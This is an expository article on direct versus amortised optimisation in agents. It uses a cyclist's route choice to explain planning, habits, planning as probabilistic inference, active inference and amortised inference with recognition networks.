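# Direct and amortised optimisation in agents: planning, habit and norm-following

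## What is the difference between working out an action and having one ready?

An agent can arrive at an action by direct or amortised optimisation. In direct optimisation, the agent computes a good action for the present situation when it has to choose, usually by searching through possible actions and their consequences. In amortised optimisation, the agent has already done most of the computing while learning, and has stored the result as a function that gives an action at once. The terms come from Bayesian statistics by way of machine learning, and Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022) brought them into the discussion of AI safety. The contrast is older than the terms, since psychologists who study animals and people have long separated goal-directed action from habit. Engineers who build learning machines also have a similar pair of terms.

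### A cyclist and a closed bridge

A cyclist rides home from work every evening. She has to cross a river, either by a bridge, which makes the ride 20 minutes long, or by a railway underpass further down, which makes it 30. She can find her way by tracing several routes on a mental map of the town and taking the quickest. Or she can turn left at the church and right at the bakery because she always does, without thinking about where either turn leads.

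This ride can illustrate most of the vocabulary. An *agent* is anything that takes in its situation and acts, with better or worse results, such as a person, a rat or a chess program. *Reward* is a number for how good the immediate result of an action is. For the cyclist, it could be minus one for every minute on the road. A *value function* gives the total reward the agent can expect from a situation onwards, so the church has a value of minus 12 if home is 12 minutes away. A *world model* is the agent's representation of what follows from each action in each situation, which for the cyclist is the mental map. *Search* means generating candidate actions or sequences of actions, using the world model to predict where each one leads, and keeping the best. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation.

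A policy describes what an agent does, however it chooses its actions, so planners have policies too. If the cyclist plans afresh every evening and always turns left at the church, that turn is part of her policy, just as it would be if she made it without thinking. A *stored* policy is one that the agent has learned and can apply without searching. On an ordinary evening, someone watching the cyclist could not tell whether she was using a stored policy or planning.

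Then the city closes the bridge, and she hears about it on the local radio before she leaves the office. If she plans her route, she removes the bridge from her map, searches again and takes the underpass. Replanning requires a little thought, but that one change to her map corrects every route that crossed the bridge, including routes she has never ridden.

If she follows her stored turns, she goes left, then right, and meets a barrier. Turning back makes the ride 45 minutes long. Suppose she stores one time for each way home and, after every ride, moves it a fifth of the way towards the time the ride took. Her stored time for the bridge rises from 20 minutes to 25, then 29, then 32.2. It now exceeds the 30 minutes she has stored for the underpass, so she changes her route on the fourth evening. When the city reopens the bridge, she does not notice because she no longer rides that way, and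 her stored time for it stays at 32.2 minutes.

A real person would start thinking at the barrier and switch to the map. But stored values really are sluggish, and Collins and Cockburn (2020), in *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning*, illustrate this with a student who walks to the campus cafeteria and happens on a stand with delicious samples from a new café. The next day, a student who plans looks up the café on her campus map and eats there. A student who relies on stored values goes back to the bland cafeteria, because going there turned out so well last time. The stored value records how good the result was but not why.

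Planning can also fail. If the cyclist missed the radio report, her map still shows an open bridge and she rides into the same barrier. A stored policy can cope with a closure if closures came up during learning. A rider who has learned to take the underpass whenever the warning sign at the church is lit will turn the right way at once, without any search. Collins and Cockburn describe how each process can be mistaken for the other, which is why experimenters find it hard to classify a piece of behaviour by looking at it.

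### Two optimisation problems

Write x for a situation, a for an action, and J(a; x) for how good that action is in that situation, for instance the total reward that follows from it. Direct optimisation solves this problem:

> Given x, find the action a that maximises J(a; x).

The answer is an action. When the next situation comes along, the agent starts again. Amortised optimisation solves a different problem, once:

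> Find the parameters θ that maximise the average of J(f(x; θ); x) over many situations x.

Here f is a function that takes in a situation and outputs an action, and θ stands for its adjustable parts, such as the entries in a table or the weights of a neural network. The optimisation produces a setting of θ, and therefore a whole policy. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) uses nearly the same formulation, but minimises a cost instead of maximising a score. Its definition of an amortised method also includes a probability distribution over situations, because the average depends on which situations count and how often. A policy learned under one distribution may not work in situations outside it, just as a cyclist who learned to turn on dry roads may not know how to turn on ice.

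If f could be any function, solving the amortised problem would also solve the direct one, because the highest possible average comes from taking the best action in every situation that occurs. Real functions have limits. Suppose that the cyclist's stored rule depends only on which junction she has reached, and that the city shuts the bridge one evening in ten. Always taking the bridge averages 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 45 = 22.5 minutes, and always taking the underpass averages 30, so the best rule of this kind is always to take the bridge. A planner who checks for closures averages 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 30 = 21 minutes, a minute and a half less. Researchers call such a loss the *amortisation gap*, the quality lost because one shared function must serve every situation. Here the whole loss falls on the closed evenings, when she gets home 15 minutes later than she needed to.

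Millidge's post defines the amortised problem a bit more narrowly, as learning a function from situations to solutions, given a set of situations paired with successful solutions. Amos treats this as one of two ways to train: the learner can compare its output with a known solution, or it can score the output with J and never see a solution. The choice matters for Millidge's claim that, with unlimited computing power, a direct optimiser would find the best action, whereas an amortised one would end up with the best possible summary of the solutions in its data, which may not include the best action. A reader objected in the comments that in reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from reward) people would use the extra computing power to gather more experience, so the data would not stay fixed. That seems right. Millidge's limit holds for a fixed set of data, and how far it applies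 elsewhere depends on where the data come from.

Another comment under the post describes how both methods can use the same J in language models. Engineers first train a reward model, a network that scores answers. They can then have the language model write many answers to each question and keep the one with the highest score, which is direct optimisation and takes a lot of computation for every question. Or they can train the language model on those scores until its first answer tends to be a good one.

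### Why "amortised"

To amortise a cost is to spread it out, as a borrower does with a loan. Amos traces the word's use in optimisation to researchers in variational inference, a family of methods for approximating probabilities. An agent amortises the effort of learning a function over all the later occasions when that function saves it from planning.

Suppose learning a policy takes 10,000 units of computation, planning takes 10 units per choice, and using the stored policy takes 0.1 units per choice. After n choices, the planner has used 10n units and the agent with the policy has used 10,000 + 0.1n. The totals are equal when n = 10,000 / (10 − 0.1), or about 1,010, so learning the policy saves computation only if the agent makes more choices than that.

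| Choices made | Planning every time | Learning a policy, then using it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 10,010 |
| 1,010 | 10,100 | 10,101 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 11,000 |

If the ride home has eight junctions, the cyclist passes the break-even point on her 127th ride. If the city redraws its streets every hundred rides and she has to relearn everything, she never reaches that point and would do better to plan each time. This calculation also assumes that both methods give equally good actions, and the closed bridge example gives reason to doubt that.

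In machine learning, having a learned function ready can save a great deal of time per use. Amos gives the example of a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and rebuild them, trained on pictures of handwritten digits. Finding a good compressed description of each image is an optimisation problem. Solving a batch of 1,024 such problems from scratch took about 8 seconds. The learned function produced answers of the same quality in 0.4 milliseconds, which Amos puts at 25,000 times faster (the rounded times give 20,000). This ratio leaves out the time spent learning the function. But training such a network means solving a batch like this at every step, possibly for millions of steps, so a slow solver can turn a few hours of training into a month.

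### Who drew the distinction

Before the 2022 post, Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) used the idea in *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* to classify reinforcement learning algorithms, after recasting the choice of action as probabilistic inference. The post explained the idea in plainer terms, replacing "iterative" with "direct", for readers who were debating whether future AI systems would pursue reward by planning or repeat behaviour learned from reward. Millidge thought the two kinds of system would differ in how safe they are.

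Writers on agent foundations, the theory of what agents are and how they work, had drawn similar distinctions before Millidge. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) discusses a remark by the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides that human taste buds favour sugar and fat because ancestors with that taste left more children, and that people still eat by that taste without computing its effect on their reproduction. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) separates processes that can try many options and keep only the best (selection) from processes that get a single path on which every step counts (control). Demski's distinction differs from Millidge's, since a chess program is a controller, having one game to play, but picks each move by a selection process. The cyclist is also a controller on any evening, and Millidge's terms further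 specify whether she runs a search while she rides.

### Other names for nearly the same thing

Several fields have a pair of words close to this one.

| Field | Worked out when needed | Ready beforehand | What the words contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, after Millidge | direct | amortised | when the computing happens |
| Bayesian inference | iterative | amortised | fitting an answer to each case, or learning one function for all cases |
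| Reinforcement learning | model-based | model-free | whether the agent consults a world model |
| Psychology of learning | goal-directed | habitual | whether the action stops when the agent no longer wants its outcome |
| Psychology of thinking | deliberate | automatic | slow and effortful, or quick and effortless |

Collins and Cockburn warn against treating the terms in each column as synonyms. They write that the pairs share a philosophical core but differ in scope and in how formally they are defined, and so are "not interchangeable".

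Some cases do not fit the columns neatly. Suppose the cyclist uses a map on Sunday to work out a better set of turns and memorises them. On Monday she rides without searching, so her action is amortised, although it came from a world model. Collins and Cockburn point to learning algorithms with this mixed character, in which a model of the environment helps to update the stored values but is not used for planning. The reverse mixture is also common. Millidge (2021), in *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, notes that the world model inside a planner is often itself an amortised function, learned once and then applied at every step of the search.

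Millidge and colleagues (2020) classify algorithms by whether they compute an answer afresh or use a learned function, and by whether that answer is a whole sequence of actions or a rule for single steps. Ordinary planning computes a sequence afresh, while ordinary model-free learning stores a rule for single steps. Because these are the two familiar combinations, people tend to mistakenly treat "model-based" and "direct" as synonyms. But some methods in control engineering compute a rule afresh for the present state, as the cyclist might if she worked out at her desk, for tonight only, what to do at each junction depending on the traffic. The fourth combination, a stored sequence that runs to the end once triggered, was almost unexplored in machine learning when they wrote. They suggest that its nearest relative is the fixed action pattern of animal behaviour.

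### A matter of degree

Few real agents rely only on working out actions or only on having them ready. Amos calls a method *fully amortised* if, once trained, it produces an answer from the situation without using J again. A *semi-amortised* method still uses J. In one common design, the method learns a first guess, then improves it for the case at hand in small steps, each in the direction that raises J fastest. If it takes no steps, it outputs the learned guess. The more steps it takes, the more the answer depends on the search. After a great many, it depends almost entirely on the search, though a bad first guess can still leave the method stuck on a poor answer.

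A value function allows the same kind of mixing in a search over sequences of actions. If the cyclist has three ways to go at each of ten junctions, a complete search must compare 3^10, or 59,049, routes. If she has a stored estimate of how far home is from every junction, she can look two junctions ahead, compare nine places and ride towards the best one. She is still planning, but estimates learned from experience replace the search over the other eight junctions. AlphaGo, the program for the board game Go that Millidge gives as an example, has a search at its core and uses learned functions to suggest moves and judge positions.

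An agent that has learned a value for each action still does some optimisation when it chooses, because it must compare those values and take the highest, but it compares only a handful of numbers that it already holds. It is therefore useful to ask how much of the work an agent does at the time of choice, and the amount can change from one occasion to the next. Millidge reads the research on people as showing that they act almost entirely from stored policies when a task is familiar or their attention is elsewhere, and plan when the task is new and they have the energy for it.

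## How can planning be treated as probabilistic inference?

In statistics, inference means working out how probable unknown facts are, given what one has observed. For example, a doctor infers an illness from its symptoms. An agent can plan in the same way by assuming it has observed a good outcome and inferring which actions probably led to it. The *prior* probability of an action is its probability before the agent takes the good outcome into account, and the *posterior* is its probability afterwards. Toussaint, in *Probabilistic inference as a model of planned behavior*, describes a goal as a "mental observation" of the future. Someone who walks past an advertisement for ice cream imagines eating some, then infers the steps that would lead to it, including the one to take now.

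### From reward to probability

The method needs a world model that gives probabilities for the next situation, and a prior over actions, which in most derivations makes every action equally likely. Together these give the probability that an agent acting at random would follow any given *trajectory* (a sequence of situations and actions), but they do not yet represent which trajectories are better.

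Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, adds that with an *optimality variable* at every step. This is an invented yes-or-no variable, O, whose probability rises with reward:

> p(O = yes | x, a) = exp(r(x, a) / α)

Here r(x, a) is the reward for taking action a in situation x, and α is the *temperature*, a positive number that sets how much differences in reward matter. Every reward has to be zero or negative because a probability cannot exceed 1. Subtracting the largest possible reward from all of them ensures this without changing the result. Suppose the cyclist loses one unit of reward per minute and the temperature is 10. The probability of a yes is then exp(−0.5), or about 0.61, for a stretch of 5 minutes and exp(−2), or about 0.14, for a stretch of 20 minutes.

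Nobody ever observes these variables. The agent sets them all to yes and applies Bayes' rule:

> p(trajectory | every step yes) ∝ p(trajectory) × exp(total reward / α)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Rewards add up along a trajectory while probabilities multiply, and the exponential turns a sum into a product, though Levine grants that it looks arbitrary at first. If every action has only one possible result, all the trajectories that the cyclist could actually ride start out equally probable, and their posterior probabilities differ only because their total rewards differ. Given a 20-minute route and a 30-minute one, the posterior probability of the shorter route is 0.52 at a temperature of 100, 0.73 at 10 and 0.99995 at 1.

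### Working backwards from the end

A long ride has too many trajectories to list, so the agent computes *backward messages* instead. The message m(x, a) is the probability that this step and all later ones get a yes if the agent takes action a in situation x and acts on its prior from then on. The message m(x) is the average of m(x, a) over actions, weighted by the prior. The agent starts at the last step, where m(x, a) is just exp(r/α), and moves back one step at a time:

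> m(x, a) = exp(r(x, a) / α) × the average of m(x′) over the situations x′ that may follow

When it reaches the present, it multiplies each action's prior by that action's message and divides by m(x). The result is the posterior.

Suppose the cyclist has two more turns to make, counts time in units of ten minutes, and uses a temperature of 1. Going left takes one unit and leads to a junction with a fast street (one unit) and a slow street (four units). Going right takes two units and leads to a junction where both streets take one unit. The message at the left junction is the average of exp(−1) and exp(−4), or 0.193, and at the right junction it is exp(−1), or 0.368. At the first turn, the message for going left is exp(−1) × 0.193 = 0.071, and for going right it is exp(−2) × 0.368 = 0.050. The posterior probability of going left is therefore 0.071 / (0.071 + 0.050), or about 0.59.

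The logarithms of these messages are value functions of a slightly unusual kind. Write Q(x, a) for α log m(x, a) and V(x) for α log m(x). When actions have certain results, the backward step becomes

> Q(x, a) = r(x, a) + V(x′)

which is the *Bellman equation*, the standard rule in reinforcement learning that an action is worth its reward plus the value of the situation it leads to. The unusual part is V. An ordinary planner would set V(x) to the highest Q among the available actions, whereas here V(x) is a soft version of that maximum, to which the worse actions also contribute. That is why the cyclist goes left only 59% of the time although the fastest ride starts there: the left junction has a bad street and the right one does not. At a temperature of 0.1 the soft maximum is nearly a hard one, and she goes left with probability 0.9999.

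Levine shows that the posterior policy maximises the expected reward plus the temperature α times the *entropy* of the agent's choices, which measures how evenly the agent spreads its probability over actions. Researchers call this maximum entropy reinforcement learning. As α approaches zero, the entropy term vanishes, leaving ordinary reward maximisation.

### When luck plays a part

So far, we have assumed that actions have certain results. Now suppose option A gives a reward of 1 for sure, while option B gives 1.8 or 0 with equal chance, an average of 0.9. The prior is uniform and the temperature is 1. After we subtract 1.8 from every reward, the probability of a yes is exp(−0.8) = 0.449 for A, 1 for B when its original reward is 1.8, and exp(−1.8) = 0.165 for B when its original reward is 0.

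If 1,000 agents choose A and 1,000 choose B, about 449 of those who chose A get a yes. Among those who chose B, all 500 lucky agents and about 83 of the 500 unlucky ones get a yes. Of the 1,032 agents who get a yes, 583 chose B, so plain conditioning gives B a probability of about 0.565, although B has a lower average reward.

The figure correctly describes what successful agents tend to have chosen. It is a poor guide to what an agent should choose, because 86% of the successful agents who chose B were lucky, while an agent about to choose B has only an even chance of luck. Conditioning on success changes the probabilities of both the action and the coin's outcome, so an agent that acts on this posterior behaves as if it could choose both.

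The same thing happens at every step of a longer problem. When results are uncertain, the backward step becomes

> Q(x, a) = r(x, a) + α log (average of exp(V(x′) / α))

and one excellent outcome can dominate the average even if it is unlikely and the alternatives are terrible. Levine describes the resulting behaviour as risk-seeking and notes that it can end disastrously.

The correction is to hold the true chances fixed. The agent looks for the distribution over trajectories that comes closest to the posterior, but it searches only among distributions that it could bring about, in which the world follows its real probabilities and only the action probabilities are free. This is a case of *variational inference*, which replaces an awkward distribution with the nearest member of a more convenient family. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two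 distributions are the same and grows as they part. With the chances fixed, the backward step averages the values themselves:

> Q(x, a) = r(x, a) + average of V(x′)

In the example, A now has a weight of exp(1) and B a weight of exp(0.9), so A's probability is about 0.525. The agent still picks B almost half the time, but only because the temperature is high. At a low enough temperature it would almost always pick A, whereas under plain conditioning, lowering the temperature makes the agent more likely to pick B.

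| Temperature | Probability of A, plain conditioning | Probability of A, true chances fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.502 |
| 1 | 0.435 | 0.525 |
| 0.1 | 0.0007 | 0.731 |
| 0.01 | practically 0 | 0.99995 |

Levine finds the correction slightly unsatisfying because the agent can no longer find the answer just by conditioning on success. Someone must also specify which parts of the model the agent may change.

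### How the method developed

Researchers treated planning as inference before they used an exponential to convert rewards into probabilities. Toussaint traces the idea to work on influence diagrams, which are charts of decisions and their consequences. That work replaced the utility of an outcome with a "success event" whose probability is proportional to that utility. Attias (2003), in *Planning by Probabilistic Inference*, dropped graded rewards and had the agent condition on reaching a goal within a set number of steps. Toussaint points out that this method finds the most probable sequence of actions given that the agent reaches the goal, and that this sequence may not belong to the policy with the highest expected reward. Raiko and Tornio independently arrived at the same idea for continuous control and named it "optimistic inference control".

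Toussaint and Amos Storkey published a method in 2006 that does recover the best policy. It treats the policy as an adjustable part of the model and keeps the success probability proportional to reward. In the example, A then succeeds with probability 1/1.8, or 0.556, and B with probability 0.5, so averaging over luck no longer favours B. After one round of inference, the policy chooses A with a probability of only 0.526, but the method repeats the inference, each time using the policy from the round before. The probability of choosing A reaches 0.74 after ten rounds and passes 0.99 after 44.

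This proportional rule is hard to apply when rewards arrive at many different times, because it is unclear which future success event to condition on. Toussaint and Storkey solved this by imagining many possible worlds, each with a single success event at a different time, and giving later times less weight. The result is equivalent to maximising the usual discounted sum of rewards. Toussaint acknowledges that, for simple problems, the method is close to a textbook algorithm called policy iteration.

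The exponential form came from control engineering, where Emanuel Todorov showed from 2006 onwards that inference could solve a class of control problems. In 2012, Hilbert Kappen and colleagues presented optimal control as inference in a graphical model. Levine reviews these approaches in his tutorial and concludes that they optimise the same objective despite their different derivations.

Also in 2012, Matthew Botvinick and Toussaint's *Planning as inference* brought the idea to cognitive neuroscience. *Goal-Directed Decision Making with Spiking Neurons* describes how this would work in the brain. The agent assumes that its actions will bring high reward, then infers the policy that makes this assumption most plausible. *Forward and Backward Inference in Spatial Cognition* applies the approach to navigation, inferring movements from a known starting point and a desired end point. Toussaint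 regards the claim that brains work this way as tentative.

### Which kind of inference is planning?

Papers have used the name "planning as inference" for several different kinds of statistical inference. Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024) compare these in *What type of inference is planning?* and conclude that planning matches none of the established kinds when actions have uncertain results.

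| Kind of inference | What the agent computes | Difficulty when results are uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | probabilities, summing over all actions and outcomes | random choice and luck both raise the total |
| Maximum a posteriori (MAP) | the single most probable trajectory | it selects the outcomes as well as the actions |
| Marginal MAP | the best fixed sequence of actions, averaging over outcomes | the agent cannot react to what happens on the way |
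| Planning | the best policy, averaging over outcomes | it still favours gambles unless the agent adjusts its attitude to risk |

The example of the cyclist and the closed bridge illustrates the difference between the last two rows. The best route fixed at the office averages 22.5 minutes, while a rule that responds to the warning sign at the church averages 21.

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues write all four kinds of inference as one optimisation problem with an energy term and an entropy term. The energy term depends on the rewards and the world model and is the same for every kind, while the entropy term differs. For planning, the entropy term leaves out the entropy of the agent's own choices, so the agent gains nothing by acting randomly. Since the four problems differ only in this term, the researchers can rank the older kinds by how well they approximate planning. They find these kinds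 adequate only where chance plays a small part.

Even with the right kind of inference, an agent can still prefer a gamble to a safe option that is better on average. Its attitude to risk depends on λ, an inverse temperature. With λ at 1, the agent values B at log((exp(1.8) + 1)/2), or 1.26, against 1 for A, and always picks B. As λ approaches zero, the value it gives B falls towards the true average of 0.9, and below a λ of about 0.25 it always picks A. Lowering λ does not solve the problem in marginal inference, because there λ also controls how random the choice is, and an agent with λ near zero would pick A and B with nearly equal probability.

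*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) avoids the problem in another way, by changing what the agent is uncertain about. The unknown is a policy, rather than a trajectory that includes lucky and unlucky events, as in Levine's derivation. Each deterministic policy (one that always gives the same action in the same situation) has a weight of exp(its expected reward). Luck affects this weight only through the average, so the agent cannot condition on it, and optimality variables are unnecessary. For the A/B choice, this gives A the corrected probability of 0.525.

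Tolpin's method agrees with maximum entropy reinforcement learning when an agent makes a single choice, but the two can differ when the agent returns to the same situation. Suppose an agent can either take a reward of 1 and finish, or wait and receive no reward. Waiting brings it back to the same choice 90% of the time and otherwise ends the episode. At a temperature of 1, Tolpin's posterior gives waiting a probability of 0.27, however often waiting leads back. The maximum entropy agent waits with probability 0.78, because its objective rewards randomness and each return allows another random choice. If waiting only wastes time, Tolpin's lower probability is more sensible.

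Tolpin interprets the remaining spread as uncertainty about the agent's preferences, where a small difference in expected reward means a weak preference between two policies. The size of the rewards therefore matters, and doubling them all would change behaviour. Inference over policies takes a lot of computation, since three actions in each of 20 situations give about 3.5 billion deterministic policies. Tolpin approximates the posterior by simulating a set of candidate policies and giving more weight to those that earn more. All the candidates face the same random events, so that differences in their scores come from the policies.

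### Not knowing how the world works

The coin in option B is random every time, but an agent may also be uncertain about a fixed fact that it could discover, such as whether a new café is any good. In *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) object that the usual formulation ignores this *epistemic* uncertainty. They argue that its "posterior probability" that an action is optimal generally has little to do with how likely the action is to be the best one, given what the agent has seen.

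In their example, an agent chooses among N actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent considers both equally likely. The rest give 0.999. An agent that expects to play more than three rounds should try action 2 first. A bad result loses 3 compared with action 1, but only in that round, while a good result gains 1 in every round. The agent's average *regret*, meaning its loss relative to an agent that knew action 2's reward from the start, is then 1.5.

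An agent that follows the usual formulation puts the average payoff into the exponential. For action 2 that average is 0, so with ten actions and a temperature of 1, the agent tries it with probability 0.04. With 100 actions the probability is below 0.004. Lowering the temperature makes the trial even rarer. O'Donoghue and colleagues find that the regret of this method grows in proportion to N at best, and typically exponentially. In *Thompson sampling*, an old method, the agent draws one possible world at random from its beliefs and does what would be best there. Its regret is 2 whatever the number of actions.

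The paper also proposes a fix called *K-learning*. The agent takes the exponential of an action's value in each world it considers possible, then averages the results to get the action's weight. At a temperature of 1, action 2 gets a weight of (exp(2) + exp(−2))/2, or 3.76, compared with 2.72 for action 1. With ten actions, the agent now tries action 2 with probability 0.13, or 0.89 if the temperature is 0.2. The regret stays below 2.2.

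This is the same average of exponentials that made the agent overvalue option B. Optimism about a coin is a mistake because the coin may land badly on every toss, but optimism about an untried action can help because one trial shows how good the action is, and the agent can use a good result in all later rounds. With both corrections, the agent averages values over chance events and exponentials of values over facts it does not yet know.

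*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) extends the argument to choices that depend on each other. In its example, an agent starts at the left end of a chain of states. The right end holds a reward of +1 or −1, with equal probability, and the agent learns which only by getting there. Each step to the right carries a tiny penalty, and the agent can leave the chain at any point without penalty. The only sensible courses are to leave at once or to go all the way.

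A *soft Q-learning* agent, which uses the value functions derived above, steps right or leaves with equal probability at each state. In a chain of 20 states, it needs about half a million attempts, on average, to reach the end. An agent that chooses "right" with the probability that it is the best action does no better, because that probability is one half at every state. Tarbouriech and colleagues instead use the probability that an action is best given that every earlier action was best too. If going right was best at the first state, the reward must be +1, so the agent keeps going right until it reaches the end. This takes two attempts on average. The probability is usually impossible to compute exactly, so they derive an approximation, VAPOR, and test it on exploration problems and Atari games.

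O'Donoghue and colleagues concede that algorithms built on the usual formulation perform extremely well in tasks where exploration is not the bottleneck, and that they are often easy to implement. They also accept that its "probabilities" can be read as dummy variables that help explain how an algorithm works, without indicating which action is best. On that reading, they object mainly to the vocabulary. A full Bayesian treatment would have the agent consider everything it might learn from each action and what it would do next, but the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of steps, so all practical methods leave something out.

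### Scoring plans by expected free energy

*Active inference* scores a plan partly by the information it is expected to yield. It is part of the free energy principle, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, according to which living things behave as if they were keeping their observations unsurprising. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (de Vries, 2026) presents active inference to engineers as a way to handle perception, learning, planning and control with a single objective. *Inferring What to Do (And What Not to)* similarly describes motives as whatever shapes an agent's prior beliefs about how it will act.

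Papers on active inference often use "policy" for a fixed sequence of actions. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, call such a sequence a plan, and keep "policy" for a rule that responds to the situation. The score of a plan is its *expected free energy*, and lower is better:

> G(plan) = risk + ambiguity − novelty

Risk is the KL divergence from the situations the agent predicts under the plan to those it prefers. The agent's preferences are a probability distribution, which can be proportional to exp(reward/α). Ambiguity is how uncertain the agent expects to be about its observations even when it knows its situation, so plans that lead to clear observations score better. Novelty is how much the agent expects to learn about how its world works.

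The last term measures information on the same scale as reward. An observation that settles a question with two equally likely answers has a novelty of log 2, or 0.69, which at a temperature of 1 makes up for 0.69 units of lost reward. A reward maximiser has no such term and values information only for the rewards that better choices will bring later. This is correct if reward is all that matters, but calculating that value requires the exponential lookahead described above. Expected free energy is easier to compute, but its formula gives credit for a discovery even if the agent can never use it.

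Risk also differs from expected reward, as the A/B choice shows. Suppose the agent knows the coin's odds and sees its payoff clearly, so ambiguity and novelty are zero. At a temperature of 1, its preferences give probabilities of 0.62 to a payoff of 1.8, 0.28 to a payoff of 1 and 0.10 to a payoff of 0. The expected free energy is 1.28 for A and 0.69 for B, so the agent chooses B, whose two possible payoffs match the spread of the preferred distribution better than A's certain payoff does. The agent prefers A only at temperatures below about 0.14.

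Existing methods usually compute expected free energy for each plan with a purpose-built search. Nuijten and colleagues show that ordinary variational inference can produce it instead. Variational inference minimises *variational free energy*, which measures how badly an approximate distribution fits a model. Their method adds three factors, called epistemic priors, to the agent's model. One favours plans that keep many situations possible, another favours situations with clear observations, and the third favours informative observations. The variational free energy then splits into the expected free energy of the plans, a term for how far the agent has to move from its prior beliefs, and a constant. These priors depend on the beliefs that the agent is trying to compute, so calling them priors stretches the usual meaning of the word.

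In the paper's tests, the extra factors were enough to make agents seek information. One test used a T-shaped maze in which the agent can visit a cue that reveals where the reward is. In a second maze, where actions had uncertain results, agents that inferred a policy did better than agents that inferred a fixed plan, as the comparison by Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues suggests they would.

### What the reformulation leaves open

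An agent that plans by inference computes a probability for each action, and it can infer hidden facts about its situation in the same way as its future actions. Engineers can also use many approximate inference algorithms, which help most when a situation has many parts. Twenty features that are each on or off make over a million situations, and a planner that stores a value for each quickly runs out of memory. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues adapt a known inference method so that messages pass only between features that affect each other. De Vries emphasises that such message passing can stop at any moment and still give a usable answer, which suits a robot with a deadline, but De Vries offers no benchmark comparisons. Toussaint concludes that the approach adds little in simple problems but is worth the effort in harder ones.

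None of this determines when the agent does the computing. With the true chances fixed, the quantity to maximise is

> the expected total of r(x, a) − α log q(a | x)

where q(a | x) is the probability of action a in situation x. An agent can do this directly, by passing messages backwards through its world model, or amortise the work by training a neural network to output q. Levine's tutorial covers both procedures. Millidge and colleagues could sort reinforcement learning algorithms into iterative and amortised ones because both kinds pursue this objective. The prior is just as flexible: Levine sets it to equal probabilities for convenience, but a habit could take its place.

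## How does a policy come to store the results of planning?

A network can learn to output the action probabilities that planning would give. The technique for training it comes from research on inferring the hidden causes of large datasets without solving each case separately.

### Learning to infer

Suppose a radio report estimates tonight's delay on the bridge, with some error. Let z be the number of minutes by which the true delay exceeds its average, and let x be the report's estimate of z. Before the report, z has a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one minute, and the report's error has the same distribution. The prior and the report therefore get equal weight, and the best estimate of z is x/2. If the report puts the delay at 3 minutes above average, the cyclist should expect it to be 1.5 minutes above average.

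Most problems have no such formula, because Bayes' rule requires a sum over every possible hidden cause. Variational inference instead takes a simple distribution q(z) and adjusts it to maximise the *evidence lower bound* (ELBO):

> ELBO = average of log p(x | z) under q − KL divergence from q to the prior

The ELBO is high when q gives most of its probability to hidden values that would explain the observation, while staying close to the prior. It equals log p(x) when q is the exact posterior and is lower otherwise. In the traffic example, if q is a bell curve centred at m, the part of the ELBO that depends on m is −(x − m)²/2 − m²/2. This is highest at m = x/2, the mean of the exact posterior.

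An iterative method makes this adjustment separately for every report. It gives 1.5 for a report of 3 and −0.5 for a report of −1, and stores nothing from one evening to the next. An amortised method sets m = wx and adjusts w to maximise the average ELBO over many reports. The result is w = 0.5, which is then used for every report, including those not seen in training. A *recognition network*, or encoder, serves the same purpose with many adjustable weights in place of w.

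Amos traces these networks to the Helmholtz machine, which Peter Dayan and colleagues described in 1995. That model had a network for inferring hidden causes, but no proper way to estimate how changing the weights would change the objective. The variational autoencoder of Kingma and Welling (2014) trains its encoder on the ELBO itself. The word "amortised" came into use at about the same time, and Amos lists a 2014 paper by Gershman and Goodman among the sources for the term.

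Millidge's post *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* also defines direct optimisation through variational inference. A reader pointed out in the comments that the formula is malformed because it compares q, a distribution over hidden values alone, with p(x, z), a distribution over observations and hidden values together. The reader proposed comparing q with the posterior p(z | x), which is correct. Both versions still give the same optimal q. Since p(x, z) = p(z | x) × p(x), they differ only by log p(x), which does not depend on q. The post's expression is the negative of the ELBO.

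The reader also found the amortised formula confusing because it uses the same symbol for the solutions in the data and the result of training, which is a set of adjusted network weights. In the reader's version, a network learns from example pairs to map x to a solution y, which can be an action just as easily as a posterior.

### From hidden causes to actions

When amortised inference is applied to behaviour, an action replaces the hidden cause, and a situation in which every optimality variable is "yes" replaces the observation. The network then takes in x and outputs q(a | x).

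For the ride with two turns, at a temperature of 1, a planner that works backwards computes a probability of 0.59 for going left at the first turn, 0.95 for taking the fast street at the left junction, and 0.5 for each street at the right junction. A policy can store just these probabilities, without the travel times used to compute them.

A network can learn these probabilities even if no planner ever runs. For a single choice, the average of r(x, a) − α log q(a | x) equals a constant minus α times the KL divergence from q to the planner's posterior. Any change to the network that raises this average brings it closer to the planner's answer. Arnez and Gomez-Villa (2026), in *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy*, derive a similar result for plans scored by expected free energy. They note that the trained network acts in a single pass, whereas a planner evaluates its world model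 thousands of times per step. Their paper is purely theoretical, and they leave open whether a real network would have the capacity to reach the optimum.

### Copying a planner's answers

The most straightforward way to train a policy is to run a planner in many situations, record its answers and fit the network to the record. The learner adjusts its weights to minimise

> the average over situations of (planner's answer − network's answer)²

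Amos calls this regression. In reinforcement learning it is called *behavioural cloning*, and the answers often come from an expert. The learner does not have to compute J, which helps when scoring an action means running a slow simulation. But it needs a solution for every training situation, and finding each one may take a full search. For language models, a comment under *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* suggests training the model to reproduce its own best answers, as scored by a reward model.

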